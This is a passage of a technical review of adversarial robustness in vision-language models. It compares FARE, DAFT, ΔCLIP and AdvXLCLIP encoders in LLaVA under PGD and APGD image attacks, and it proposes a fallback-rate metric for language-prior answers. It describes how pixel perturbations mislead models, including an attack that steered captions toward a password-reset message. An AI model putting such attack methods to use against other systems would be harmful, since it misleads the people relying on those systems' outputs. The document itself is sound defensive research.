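DAFT, from July 2026, adds captions to FARE's target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, train on COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by people. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^-)) - \cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^+)) + a,\; 0\big) + \gamma \left\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

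Here c⁺ is the photograph's own caption, and c⁻ is the other caption in the batch that best matches the attacked image. The first term reaches zero once c⁺ matches better than c⁻ by the margin a, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.2. The second term is FARE's loss, with a weight γ of 0.5.

The choice of wrong caption strongly affects how robust the encoder becomes. For the banana photograph, a caption about a dog on a beach is too easy to reject, so training on it teaches the encoder little. Rejecting a caption about a green banana depends on colour. Standard DAFT uses the most similar wrong caption, and LLaVA's average accuracy on four VQA datasets under a 2/255 attack was 30.1%. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar caption instead, accuracy was 3.4%.

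Most of DAFT's robustness seems to come from the CLIP target, which it shares with FARE. The CLIP target alone gave 29.0%, and captions alone gave 24.2%. Adding captions to the CLIP target raised the result by 1.1 points, while adding class labels lowered it to 25.9%. With 1,000 samples per dataset, the 95% margin on a difference between two runs is about ±2 points if the runs are treated as independent, so the benefit of captions for VQA is uncertain.

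*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two variants of this training. PMG-AFT matches the original model's predictions instead of its vectors, while AdvFLYP matches both and trains on image-text pairs from the web.

### Why staying close to CLIP helps, and what it may cost

LLaVA's projector and language model were trained on CLIP's vectors. If a robust encoder gives nearly the same vector as CLIP for the banana photograph, the rest of the model should give the same answer. A developer can then replace the encoder without retraining anything else.

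FARE's loss applies to the single vector that CLIP compares with text, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses the 576 patch vectors. The same network produces both, but the loss doesn't constrain the patch vectors directly. This mismatch may explain some of the accuracy that LLaVA loses on clean images when FARE's encoder replaces the original CLIP encoder.

Malik and colleagues argue that staying compatible with CLIP also limits an encoder's robustness, because it rules out more stable representations that differ too much from CLIP's. They don't derive the limit, but an example shows how one could arise. Suppose two photographs of the same banana, one with a faint green tinge, have pixel values that differ by at most 8/255. An image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both, so FARE's loss pulls its vector towards both of the original CLIP vectors. If those are a distance d apart, the middle image's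 vector must be at least d/2 from one of them. An encoder that didn't have to match CLIP could be more robust by giving all three images almost the same vector, but those vectors would no longer reflect the tinge.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because FARE's small-scale training could also explain the evidence. Malik and colleagues point out in *Robust-LLaVA* that FARE's training is very short. The encoders that beat it were trained on far more images, and most have a language model trained around them. AdPO's loss has no term for the distance from CLIP's vectors, yet its robustness was still limited under APGD-Ensemble, which suggests that small-scale training may be part of the problem. Removing the tie to CLIP is not enough by itself, since an encoder trained adversarially from scratch on ImageNet gave LLaVA an average VQA accuracy of 10.12% under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255,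 below FARE's 14.19%. A better test of the cap would be to train an encoder with FARE's loss on billions of images.

### Adversarial pretraining at scale

The alternative is to make the encoder robust while it first learns to match images with text. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this with ΔCLIP. For a batch of N images x_i with captions c_i, the main part of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(c_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(c_k))/\tau}}$$

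where τ is a scaling factor that the model learns. A matching term picks the right image for each caption. The attacker chooses perturbations δ_i that make images match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to restore the right pairs. This is close to TeCoA's loss, but every batch brings new captions in place of a fixed list of classes. Captions can mention colours, positions and printed words, so the encoder has a reason to preserve them.

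The images come from DataComp-1B, a collection gathered from the web, and half of the captions are synthetic. The text encoder trains on clean data first and then stays frozen. Wang and colleagues also add a loss for writing captions, which they found helped both clean accuracy and robustness. Training has three stages:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
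| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The small images reduce the computation needed. An image in the first stage has 64 patches, compared with 576 in the last. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips and processed about 5.8 billion images, roughly 2,000 times as many as FARE's two epochs on ImageNet.

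AdvXL (2024) first trains its image encoder on adversarially perturbed web images, using the outputs of CLIP's frozen text encoder as targets. It then trains the encoder adversarially on ImageNet classification. Malik and colleagues also tested AdvXLCLIP, their name for versions without the ImageNet stage.

The ImageNet stage appears to reduce accuracy on questions about text in images. On clean images from TextVQA, LLaVA scored 42.26% with AdvXLCLIP-H and 20.96% with AdvXL-H. Classifying ImageNet images rarely requires reading, so the final stage may have trained the encoder to discard the details of printed words.

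These encoders don't reproduce CLIP's vectors, so developers have to train a vision-language model to use them. Malik and colleagues follow LLaVA's standard procedure. They first train the projector on image-text pairs, then train the projector and language model together on questions and instructions, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. This takes more work than replacing an encoder, but the language model can adapt to the robust vectors.

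### A linear test of which encoders will transfer

Training a full vision-language model for every candidate encoder would be expensive. Malik and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper test, which measures how much of CLIP's representation a single matrix W can recover from a robust encoder, φ_r:

1. Freeze the robust encoder and CLIP's image encoder, φ_c.
2. Train W on ImageNet images so that Wφ_r(x) matches φ_c(x).
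3. Use Wφ_r(x) with CLIP's text encoder to classify images from other datasets.
4. Attack those images with ten PGD steps at 1/255 and record the accuracy.

The main text of the 2026 paper gives a cosine loss for the matching:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(1-\cos(\phi_c(x_i),\, W\phi_r(x_i))\big)$$

where B is the number of images in a batch. The appendix gives a squared distance instead, as does *Robust-LLaVA*, so anyone repeating the test should state which loss they used.

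A matrix can only rotate, stretch and combine the robust features, so it can't restore information they lack. Malik and colleagues report in *Robust-LLaVA* that encoders trained only on ImageNet, such as ViT-B and ResNet-101, fell below 60% accuracy under attack on every dataset. The two AdvXL encoders kept their robustness and gained much of CLIP's ability to classify unfamiliar categories. They again did much better than ViT-B when used in LLaVA.

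This is only modest evidence that the test predicts transfer. Malik and colleagues put only one of the low-scoring encoders into LLaVA, and their published results for the test don't include AdvXLCLIP, which later performed best. The test also measures classification, so it can miss abilities that VQA needs. AdvXL-H did well on the test, but LLaVA's accuracy on clean TextVQA was 20.96% with AdvXL-H and 31.0% with FARE. The test is best used to reject weak candidates before a small VQA trial of the others.

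### Training the whole model adversarially

Training a robust encoder does not adversarially train the projector or the language model. Malik and colleagues added adversarial training during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions. The min-max problem is the same as before, except that the loss is computed on the model's written answer. The training attack uses three PGD steps at 4/255. The vision encoder stays frozen, while the projector and the language model learn to give the correct answer from the attacked image. The table shows average accuracy on four VQA datasets.

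| Vision encoder | Tuning of the rest of LLaVA | Clean | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | Ordinary | 54.5% | 0% |
| Standard CLIP | Adversarial | 36.5% | 0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Adversarial | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With standard CLIP, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18 points and gave no protection. Malik and colleagues suggest that it destabilizes the link between images and language when the visual features are fragile. Wang, Xie and colleagues saw the same failure when they adversarially tuned standard CLIP, and they call the result a "completely crashed model".

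Language priors may have played a part. If an attack makes the visual tokens for a banana resemble those for a skateboard, the training still requires the answer "yellow". The question is then a more reliable clue than the image, so training can push the language model to use the image less. The model must still use the image to some extent, because otherwise the attack would have no effect and accuracy would stay at the blind level instead of falling to 0%.

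With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy under APGD-Ensemble by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Each average covers 2,000 samples, so the 95% margin on each difference is about ±3 points if the two models' scores are treated as independent. The gain under APGD-Ensemble is probably real, but the clean loss could be due to chance. Under plain APGD at the same budget, the gain was only 1.5 points.

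Extending adversarial training to the projector's first training stage raised VQA accuracy under APGD-Ensemble only from 30.2% to 30.7%, and training with five PGD steps worked no better than with three. Updating the vision encoder as well made the model less robust, lowering its captioning CIDEr score under APGD-Ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1.

Wang, Xie and colleagues did update the encoder in their adversarially tuned model, Δ²LLaVA, but at a twentieth of the base learning rate. They started from ΔCLIP and tuned with attacks at 8/255. Under attacks of that size, accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. The slow learning rate may have preserved the encoder's robust features, although the two experiments also used different encoders and attack settings.

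Some of these gains could come from stronger language priors, since the language model learns to produce the correct answer when the visual evidence is misleading. Comparing each model's blind accuracy before and after adversarial tuning would help show how much.

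## Comparing robust and standard encoders

The most useful comparison comes from Malik and colleagues, who put standard CLIP and several robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran the same attacks on each. The table gives accuracy on 500 sampled images per dataset. OKVQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the image. L, H and G stand for the large, huge and giant versions of an encoder.

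| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | CLIP | 75.46% | 28.40% | 26.34% | 0% |
| | FARE | 67.10% | 40.94% | 35.72% | 19.12% |
| | Sim-CLIP | 65.08% | 40.70% | 36.14% | 21.76% |
| | AdvXL-G | 67.50% | 50.98% | 39.50% | 32.36% |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.38% | 57.82% | 45.26% | 37.60% |
| TextVQA | CLIP | 42.86% | 6.20% | 6.52% | 0% |
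| | FARE | 31.00% | 15.52% | 11.14% | 5.66% |
| | Sim-CLIP | 24.86% | 13.18% | 8.52% | 4.74% |
| | AdvXL-G | 22.64% | 17.28% | 11.94% | 9.42% |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 38.98% | 29.50% | 19.46% | 16.44% |
| OKVQA | CLIP | 56.32% | 11.72% | 8.12% | 0% |
| | FARE | 52.40% | 30.36% | 22.92% | 8.08% |
| | Sim-CLIP | 53.04% | 30.88% | 22.96% | 12.80% |
| | AdvXL-G | 52.00% | 39.92% | 31.52% | 25.12% |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 53.80% | 47.88% | 35.40% | 26.60% |
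| VizWiz | CLIP | 43.55% | 9.83% | 8.94% | 0% |
| | FARE | 43.65% | 36.91% | 33.89% | 23.91% |
| | Sim-CLIP | 42.49% | 27.25% | 19.44% | 13.15% |
| | AdvXL-G | 41.08% | 32.54% | 27.33% | 22.70% |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 42.27% | 36.83% | 30.01% | 23.04% |
| Average | CLIP | 54.55% | 14.04% | 12.48% | 0% |
| | FARE | 48.54% | 30.93% | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| | Sim-CLIP | 46.37% | 28.00% | 21.77% | 13.12% |
| | AdvXL-G | 45.81% | 35.18% | 27.57% | 22.40% |
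| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.86% | 43.01% | 32.53% | 25.92% |

AdvXLCLIP-L does best under APGD-Ensemble, averaging 11.7 points more than FARE. Each average covers 2,000 questions, so the 95% interval for that gap is roughly 9 to 14 points, even without pairing the questions. FARE and Sim-CLIP are too close to rank. Even the best encoder loses half its clean accuracy under this attack.

FARE and AdvXL-G score within two points of each other on average under plain APGD at 8/255, but eight points apart under the stronger APGD-Ensemble attack. An evaluator who used only plain APGD might have concluded that training on web-scale data adds little.

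On VizWiz, FARE scores about the same as AdvXLCLIP-L under APGD-Ensemble, which doesn't fit the overall ranking. But *Robust-LLaVA* reported only 12.42% for FARE there, about half the figure reported later, with an attack of the same kind and budget. The language model's training differed and the sampled images may have too, so a single VizWiz score is weak evidence for preferring one encoder over another.

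Whether the robust encoder is worth its clean cost depends on how often attacks happen. If c is the clean accuracy it loses and g is the accuracy it gains under attack, it gives more correct answers overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

$$q = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Using the averages in the table, that share is 2.69 / (2.69 + 25.92), or about 9%, for AdvXLCLIP-L and 30% for FARE. For FARE on TextVQA, it is 68%. The calculation treats every wrong answer as equally bad. But a wrong answer that an attacker wanted may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, in which case a robust encoder would be worth using at a lower rate of attack.

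### What robustness costs on clean images

The clean cost varies a lot between datasets. These are the relative drops from standard CLIP:

| Encoder | TextVQA | VQA v2 | OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 28% | 11% | 7% | None |
| Sim-CLIP | 42% | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| AdvXL-G | 47% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 9% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

For every encoder, the drop is largest on TextVQA, where the model has to read words in the picture. This suggests that robust encoders lose the most accuracy when the answer must come from the image. A rough test of this is to divide the loss by the gap between clean and blind accuracy, which measures how much the image contributes.

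On VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scored about 44%. If LLaVA's accuracy without the image is similar, the image contributes about 31 points, and FARE's loss of 8.36 points is 27% of that. Printed words are hard to guess from a question, so accuracy without the image is probably low on TextVQA. Even if it is zero, FARE loses 28% of the image's contribution there. By this measure, FARE loses about the same share on both datasets, and its raw loss looks smaller on VQA v2 because language priors supply much of the score. AdvXLCLIP-L also loses similar shares, about 10% on VQA v2 and 9% on TextVQA.

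So this interpretation is reasonably well supported for those two encoders, though the blind figure comes from a different model. It doesn't apply to AdvXL-G, which loses about 26% of the image's contribution on VQA v2 and at least 47% on TextVQA, probably because of its final ImageNet training stage.

Robust encoders may also miss faint detail. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can darken a pale background by 4 steps and lighten the letters by 4, erasing any lettering that differs from its background by 8 steps or less. An encoder that resists every such change must produce nearly the same output with or without that lettering. Most printed words have much higher contrast, so this effect can explain only part of the loss.

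The results on VizWiz are harder to interpret. In the 2025 paper that introduced ΔCLIP, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA scored 54.1% on VizWiz with standard CLIP, 55.4% with FARE and 55.7% with TeCoA. The same TeCoA encoder cut accuracy on TextVQA from 46.1% to 20.4%. An encoder that makes reading so much worse seems unlikely to help with blurred photographs taken by blind people.

"Unanswerable" questions could explain this. Suppose they make up a quarter of the dataset. If accuracy on them rises from 40% to 55% because the model extracts less from the image and answers "unanswerable" more often, while accuracy on the other questions falls from 45% to 40%, the total stays at 43.75%. Scoring the answerable questions separately would show whether this is happening. Until then, the lack of a drop in accuracy on clean VizWiz images shouldn't count as evidence that FARE preserves vision.

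### ΔCLIP and DAFT

ΔCLIP, like AdvXLCLIP, was trained on adversarially perturbed web images from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues put it into LLaVA and attacked 500 samples per dataset with a staged attack similar to APGD-Ensemble. The clean scores cover all available samples.

| Encoder | Image size | VQA v2: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | TextVQA: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
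| Standard CLIP-L | 224 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 37.0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA-L | 224 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| FARE-L | 224 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 26.2% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| ΔCLIP-H | 336 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 29.8% | 17.7% |

The two research groups' results agree well. FARE's accuracy on VQA v2 at 8/255 is 20.7% here and 19.12% in the tests by Malik and colleagues. ΔCLIP-H also closely matches AdvXLCLIP-H, which Malik and colleagues tested on TextVQA and found to score 42.26% on clean images and 17.76% under APGD-Ensemble. (Some of the same researchers developed both encoders, so it isn't surprising that they perform alike.)

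The standard CLIP encoder in this table works at the lower resolution, which may explain why ΔCLIP also appears to beat it on clean images. In a separate set of clean tests, standard CLIP at 336 pixels scored 76.6% on VQA v2 and 46.1% on TextVQA, while ΔCLIP scored 75.9% and 45.1%. This loss of about a point on each is very small compared with the gain under attack, where ΔCLIP scored 41.1% and standard CLIP scored 0%.

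DAFT, the 2026 method that adds captions to FARE's training target, makes a much smaller improvement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else and report that it beats earlier methods under attack. But the captions themselves added only about a point, which could be due to chance. DAFT's average VQA accuracy of 30.1% was measured at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the largest one in the tables above, so it can't be compared with AdvXLCLIP-L's 25.92%.

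In one of the paper's examples, the models fail differently on the same picture. The question was "What ride is in the middle of the image?", and the correct answer was a Ferris wheel. Under attack, LLaVA answered "None" with standard CLIP, "Carousel" with TeCoA, "Bus" with FARE and "Ferris wheel" with DAFT. "Carousel" is a sensible guess from knowing only that the question is about a ride, while there was a bus in the picture. All three wrong answers score zero. A single selected example doesn't show how common each kind of error is.

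### Size, resolution and retraining

Robust encoders often differ from standard CLIP in more than their adversarial training, and some of those differences could affect the scores.

Encoder size seems to matter least. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture and size as standard CLIP and FARE, yet is far more robust than either. Under APGD-Ensemble, the larger AdvXLCLIP-H was more accurate than AdvXLCLIP-L by 0.3 points on OKVQA and 1.3 on TextVQA, both within sampling error. AdvXL-G is larger still but does worse than AdvXLCLIP-L.

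Clean accuracy depends a good deal on image resolution. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' TextVQA results, standard CLIP scored 46.1% with 336-pixel images and 37.0% with 224-pixel images. FARE, at 224 pixels, scored 27.1% in the same tests as the 336-pixel CLIP. Comparing those two scores would suggest that FARE loses 41% of clean accuracy, but comparing FARE with standard CLIP at 224 pixels gives a loss of 29%. That is almost the same as the 28% that Malik and colleagues found after retraining FARE at 336 pixels, which makes it fairly safe to attribute that part of the loss to FARE's training. Malik and colleagues used the AdvXL encoders as published, so their comparison of AdvXL with FARE may not match resolution as closely.

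The effect of retraining the language model is the hardest to isolate. AdvXLCLIP-L requires this retraining, while FARE doesn't. Malik and colleagues describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-in baselines, but also say the whole comparison uses LLaVA's standard two-stage training. Their Sim-CLIP scores under plain APGD are identical to two decimal places in two sets of results, one supposedly from full fine-tuning of the language model and the other from LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match on every score, so at least one description seems wrong for Sim-CLIP.

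FARE's results differ between the two papers, but its average under APGD-Ensemble changes little, from 13.2% in *Robust-LLaVA* to 14.2% in the 2026 paper. Both averages are well below AdvXLCLIP-L's 25.9%. Retraining alone isn't enough either, since the encoder trained only on ImageNet did worse than FARE. A cleaner experiment would be to train LLaVA the same way around FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L and report both results.

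Standard CLIP also learned from different data, OpenAI's private image collection, while both AdvXLCLIP and ΔCLIP learned from other web data. Properly measuring how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images would require an encoder of the same size trained on the same web data without attacks.

### Using both encoders at once

A developer might give LLaVA both encoders, since the standard one reads better and the robust one resists attacks better. Malik and colleagues tested this under plain APGD. On TextVQA, the combination of standard CLIP and AdvXL-G scored 46.22% on clean images, compared with 24.34% for AdvXL-G alone. But at 4/255 the combination scored only 8.96%, close to standard CLIP's 8.66% and well below AdvXL-G's 15.96%.

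The same thing happened on VQA v2, where the combined model scored 76.26% on clean images and 32.56% at 4/255, while AdvXL-G alone scored 52.12% at 4/255. The attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to mislead the weaker encoder, and the language model cannot reliably identify which set of visual tokens to ignore.

### Natural variation

A photograph can be difficult even without an attack, for example when an object is partly hidden, lies at an odd angle or has a misleading label stuck to it. Although robust encoders cope better with attacks, small-scale robust encoders often cope worse than standard ones with these photographs.

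Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models, including three standard OpenAI CLIP encoders, four versions of FARE and two of TeCoA. Their test images came from three kinds of source:

- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that an older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, although people recognize about 90% of them.
- The typographic sets add misleading words. One of them, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with the wrong name physically attached.
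- The third set contains generated pictures of animals. A genetic algorithm searched for image descriptions, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day, that produced pictures a classifier got wrong.

Robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most of these tests. In classification it averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below standard CLIP on both. Only ImageNet-A consists entirely of unaltered photographs, so the label "natural" applies only loosely to the collection as a whole. The ImageNet-A result agrees with separate tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, who classified clean images by comparing them with text labels. They also used ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

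| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP-L, 224 pixels | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% |
| OpenCLIP-L, a standard encoder trained on public data | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| ΔCLIP-H, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% |

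FARE trained at 4/255 loses less than 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 47 on ImageNet-A, so testing only on ImageNet would miss most of the decline. Doubling the perturbation limit used in training from 2/255 to 4/255 made it worse on all three sets.

As with shifted images, robustness to small pixel changes may not help here. A photograph of the banana on its side or on a patterned cloth is far outside the 4/255 range that FARE's training covers, so the training loss doesn't constrain how the encoder treats it.

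That explains a lack of improvement, but not why accuracy falls so far. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that short adversarial training on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to that dataset. At least for FARE, the drop must come from the adversarial part of the training. The new encoder starts as a copy of CLIP, so on clean images alone FARE's loss would start at zero and there would be nothing to learn. Adversarial training may lead the encoder to stop using faint details that an attacker can easily alter but that also help to identify objects in unusual photographs.

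More varied training data seems to prevent much of this damage. ΔCLIP scores about the same as OpenCLIP on ImageNet-A and slightly higher on ObjectNet, so its gap from OpenAI's CLIP may come from the training data rather than adversarial training. ΔCLIP is also larger and works at a higher resolution, which probably helps. However, it is clearly weaker on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where it scored 37.8%, compared with about 62% for both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 18.2%.

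Jia and colleagues' audit has less clear implications for VQA. They included a VQA test, with questions that GPT-4o wrote for the ImageNet-A and animal pictures, but for the CLIP encoders they used CLIP-ViL, an older system that processes the question with a small recurrent network instead of a large language model. They acknowledge that testing frozen encoders with added components may not reflect how a complete vision-language model behaves. LLaVA might compensate for some of the lost visual information or fall back on its language prior.

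The audit also covers FARE and TeCoA but not AdvXLCLIP or ΔCLIP, so it isn't evidence against robust encoders in general. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues claim that large-scale robust encoders also make LLaVA more resistant to common image corruptions. Both findings can be true, because noise and blur are a different problem from unusual scenes. Before replacing an encoder, a developer should test the new one on shifted, rotated and otherwise difficult photographs as well as attacked ones.

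### How far the results for LLaVA-1.5 reach

Nearly all of this evidence on VQA under attack comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. In an earlier study, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and encoders trained on ImageNet. Their comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on plain APGD, and differences between standard encoders under that attack may poorly predict how they would hold up against a stronger one.

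The advantage of large-scale robust training extends to at least one other design. OpenFlamingo-7B uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model, which takes in visual features through additional attention layers. Malik and colleagues found that AdvXLCLIP-L outperformed both CLIP and FARE on every task they tried with OpenFlamingo. They averaged clean accuracy and accuracy under APGD-Ensemble, so AdvXLCLIP-L could have scored higher overall despite being less accurate on clean images.

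Results could differ for newer models such as Qwen3-VL, which passes features from three levels of its encoder to the language model. A replacement encoder trained like FARE, to match only CLIP's final vector, might not supply usable features at the other levels. The developer would probably have to retrain the language model, and accuracy on clean images could fall by more or less than in LLaVA. In models without a vision encoder, any adversarial training would have to involve the whole model.

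A stronger language model could also make a robust encoder's drop in accuracy on clean images look smaller. If the language model answers more questions correctly without the image, accuracy will fall less even if the encoder destroys just as much visual information.

Standard encoders in newer open models are probably vulnerable to an attacker who has the weights, since nothing in ordinary training protects them. The high success rate of Wani and colleagues' PGD attack, in a study whose models included Qwen3-VL-2B, supports this. Large-scale robust training will probably still outperform brief fine-tuning in newer models, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages. To learn how a robust encoder would affect a 2026 model, an evaluator needs to test that model with both a robust and a standard encoder, keeping the resolution and language model training the same, and measure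 its blind accuracy each time.

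## Telling prior-driven answers from answers based on the image

When an attack changes a model's answer from "green" to "yellow" for a photograph of an unripe banana, the model may have fallen back on its language prior. Counting such cases over many questions gives the fallback rate. This rate helps distinguish failing to use the image from misreading it, since both errors get the same score.

### Calculating the fallback rate

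The evaluator needs three answers to each question from the same model: the clean answer a, the blind answer b and the answer under attack, a′. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask each question twice with the original image, and set aside any question on which the answer changes by itself.
2. Ask again with the image withheld, using several replacement images, and set aside any question on which the blind answers disagree.
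3. Attack the image, using the model's clean answer as the label.
4. Take the questions with a ≠ b, find those on which the attack changed the answer, and count how many changed to b.

$$\text{fallback rate} = \frac{\#\{a \neq b,\ a' = b\}}{\#\{a \neq b,\ a' \neq a\}}$$

The label in step 3 matters when the model's answer on the clean image is wrong. If the model answers "green" for a yellow banana, an ordinary attack on the reference answer, "yellow", pushes the model away from the answer it would give if it fell back on its language prior.

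| Clean | Blind | Under attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | yellow | green | The image still supports the answer |
| green | yellow | yellow | Fallback, or false evidence of a yellow banana |
| green | yellow | purple | False visual evidence |
| yellow | yellow | yellow | Impossible to tell |
| yellow | yellow | purple | False visual evidence that outweighs the prior |

In an invented example, a model's clean and blind answers differ on 500 questions, none of them yes/no. An attack changes 300 of the clean answers, and 180 of the new answers match the blind answer. The fallback rate is 180/300, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points.

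Some of those matches are coincidences, since false visual evidence will sometimes point to "yellow" too. To estimate how many, the evaluator shuffles the blind answers among questions of the same type, so that one colour question receives another's blind answer, and counts the matches again. Suppose the average over many shuffles is 25%. If real fallbacks always land on the blind answer and other flips do so 25% of the time, the share f of real fallbacks satisfies

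$$f + 0.25\,(1 - f) = 0.60$$

which gives f ≈ 0.47, or about 140 of the 300 flips.

The example leaves out yes/no questions because they would distort the rate. If the clean answer is "no" and the blind answer is "yes", any flip between the two produces the blind answer, whatever caused it. If 120 of the 300 flips had come from yes/no questions, all 120 would have counted as fallbacks, compared with only 60 of the other 180. An unrestricted shuffle hides this problem because it gives many yes/no questions a blind answer equal to the clean one, so the chance rate might come out near 50% when it is really 100%. The shuffle should allow only blind answers that differ from the clean answer. Questions that name two options, such as "Is the banana yellow or green?", have the same problem.

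For two-answer questions, comparing flips toward the blind answer with flips away from it is more useful. Suppose an attack flips 80% of the clean answers that differ from the blind answer, but only 40% of those that match it. The prior probably makes the attack easier in the first group and harder in the second, although the model may also have been less sure of its clean answers in the first group.

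Even a corrected fallback rate needs some caution. An untargeted attack tends to produce whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach, and that may be the blind answer if it was already the model's second choice on the clean image. A feature attack is a useful comparison because it changes the visual features without referring to any answer. The attack must also be strong, because if accuracy stays flat as the perturbation budget grows, the fallback rate may describe only the answers that were easiest to change.

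### Which wrong answers an attack can reach

The wording of a question limits which wrong answers an attack can easily produce. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, ran targeted attacks on two VQA models that chose from a fixed list of answers. Their attack raised the probability of the target answer, lowered that of the model's current answer, and penalized the perturbation only when it approached a set limit. They report success rates above 90%, but found it difficult to produce a target answer that did not fit the question. By the same logic, it would be easier to make the model answer "blue" for the banana than "tennis".

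The limit on perturbation size was probably not the main obstacle. Xu and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of 20 per pixel value, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, while the 8/255 attacks discussed earlier change no value by more than 8. A strong enough attack can sometimes overcome the mismatch, at least in captioning, as the "Please Reset Your Password" captions in *Robust-LLaVA* showed. But a request for a caption restricts the reply less than a question about colour does.

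This is why the shuffle has to stay within question types. An attack on a colour question usually changes the answer to another colour, and only a few colours are common. Shuffling across the whole dataset would pair many colour questions with blind answers such as "2" or "tennis". That would make the chance rate too low, so ordinary misreadings would look like fallbacks.

### Comparing accuracy under attack with blind accuracy

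Blind accuracy is a useful reference point for accuracy under attack, provided that both come from the same model and questions. If every answer scores 0 or 1, the share of questions that the model gets right under attack but wrong without the image is at least

$$A_{\text{adv}} - A_{\text{blind}}$$

A score above blind accuracy therefore suggests that, lucky guesses aside, the attacked image still helps with some questions. LLaVA with the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L scored 16.44% on TextVQA under APGD-Ensemble. If its blind accuracy there were 5%, at least 11 of those points would come from questions it could not answer blind. On VQA v2 it scored 37.60%, but a question-only model reached about 44% on that dataset, so the VQA v2 score doesn't show that the attacked image helped.

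A model's accuracy under attack can match its accuracy without the image whether or not it is ignoring the image, so its answers have to be compared question by question. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right without the image and 40 right under attack. If they are the same 40, the model may be ignoring the attacked image. If only 15 are the same, the model under attack misses 25 questions it got right without the image and gets 25 others right that it had missed.

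When the score falls below blind accuracy, the perturbation is doing more than hiding the image. If a question about a banana's color makes "yellow" 50 times as likely as "blue" before the model sees the image, withholding the image leaves that ratio in place. A perturbation can reverse it by making the visual tokens resemble those of a blue banana strongly enough. This helps explain why the standard encoder scores 0% under APGD-Ensemble. Some of the wrong answers may still come from the prior, on questions where the prior is wrong.

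### Errors that match the blind answer

Models also give prior-driven wrong answers when nobody attacks the image. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, present 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, mostly from school exams and driving tests. They call an error "sticky-prior" if the model chose the same wrong option with the image as without it. Among five proprietary models, an average of 41.95% of errors were of this kind:

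| Model | Sticky-prior errors, share of errors | Sticky-prior errors, share of all questions | Error rate with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.16% | 5.54% | 12.08% |
| o3 | 44.59% | 9.57% | 23.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 42.64% | 14.39% | 35.56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.90% | 15.18% | 38.95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47% | 8.21% | 26.30% |

(Dividing the second column of figures by the third gives slightly lower shares than the first, perhaps because the published shares are averages over subjects.)

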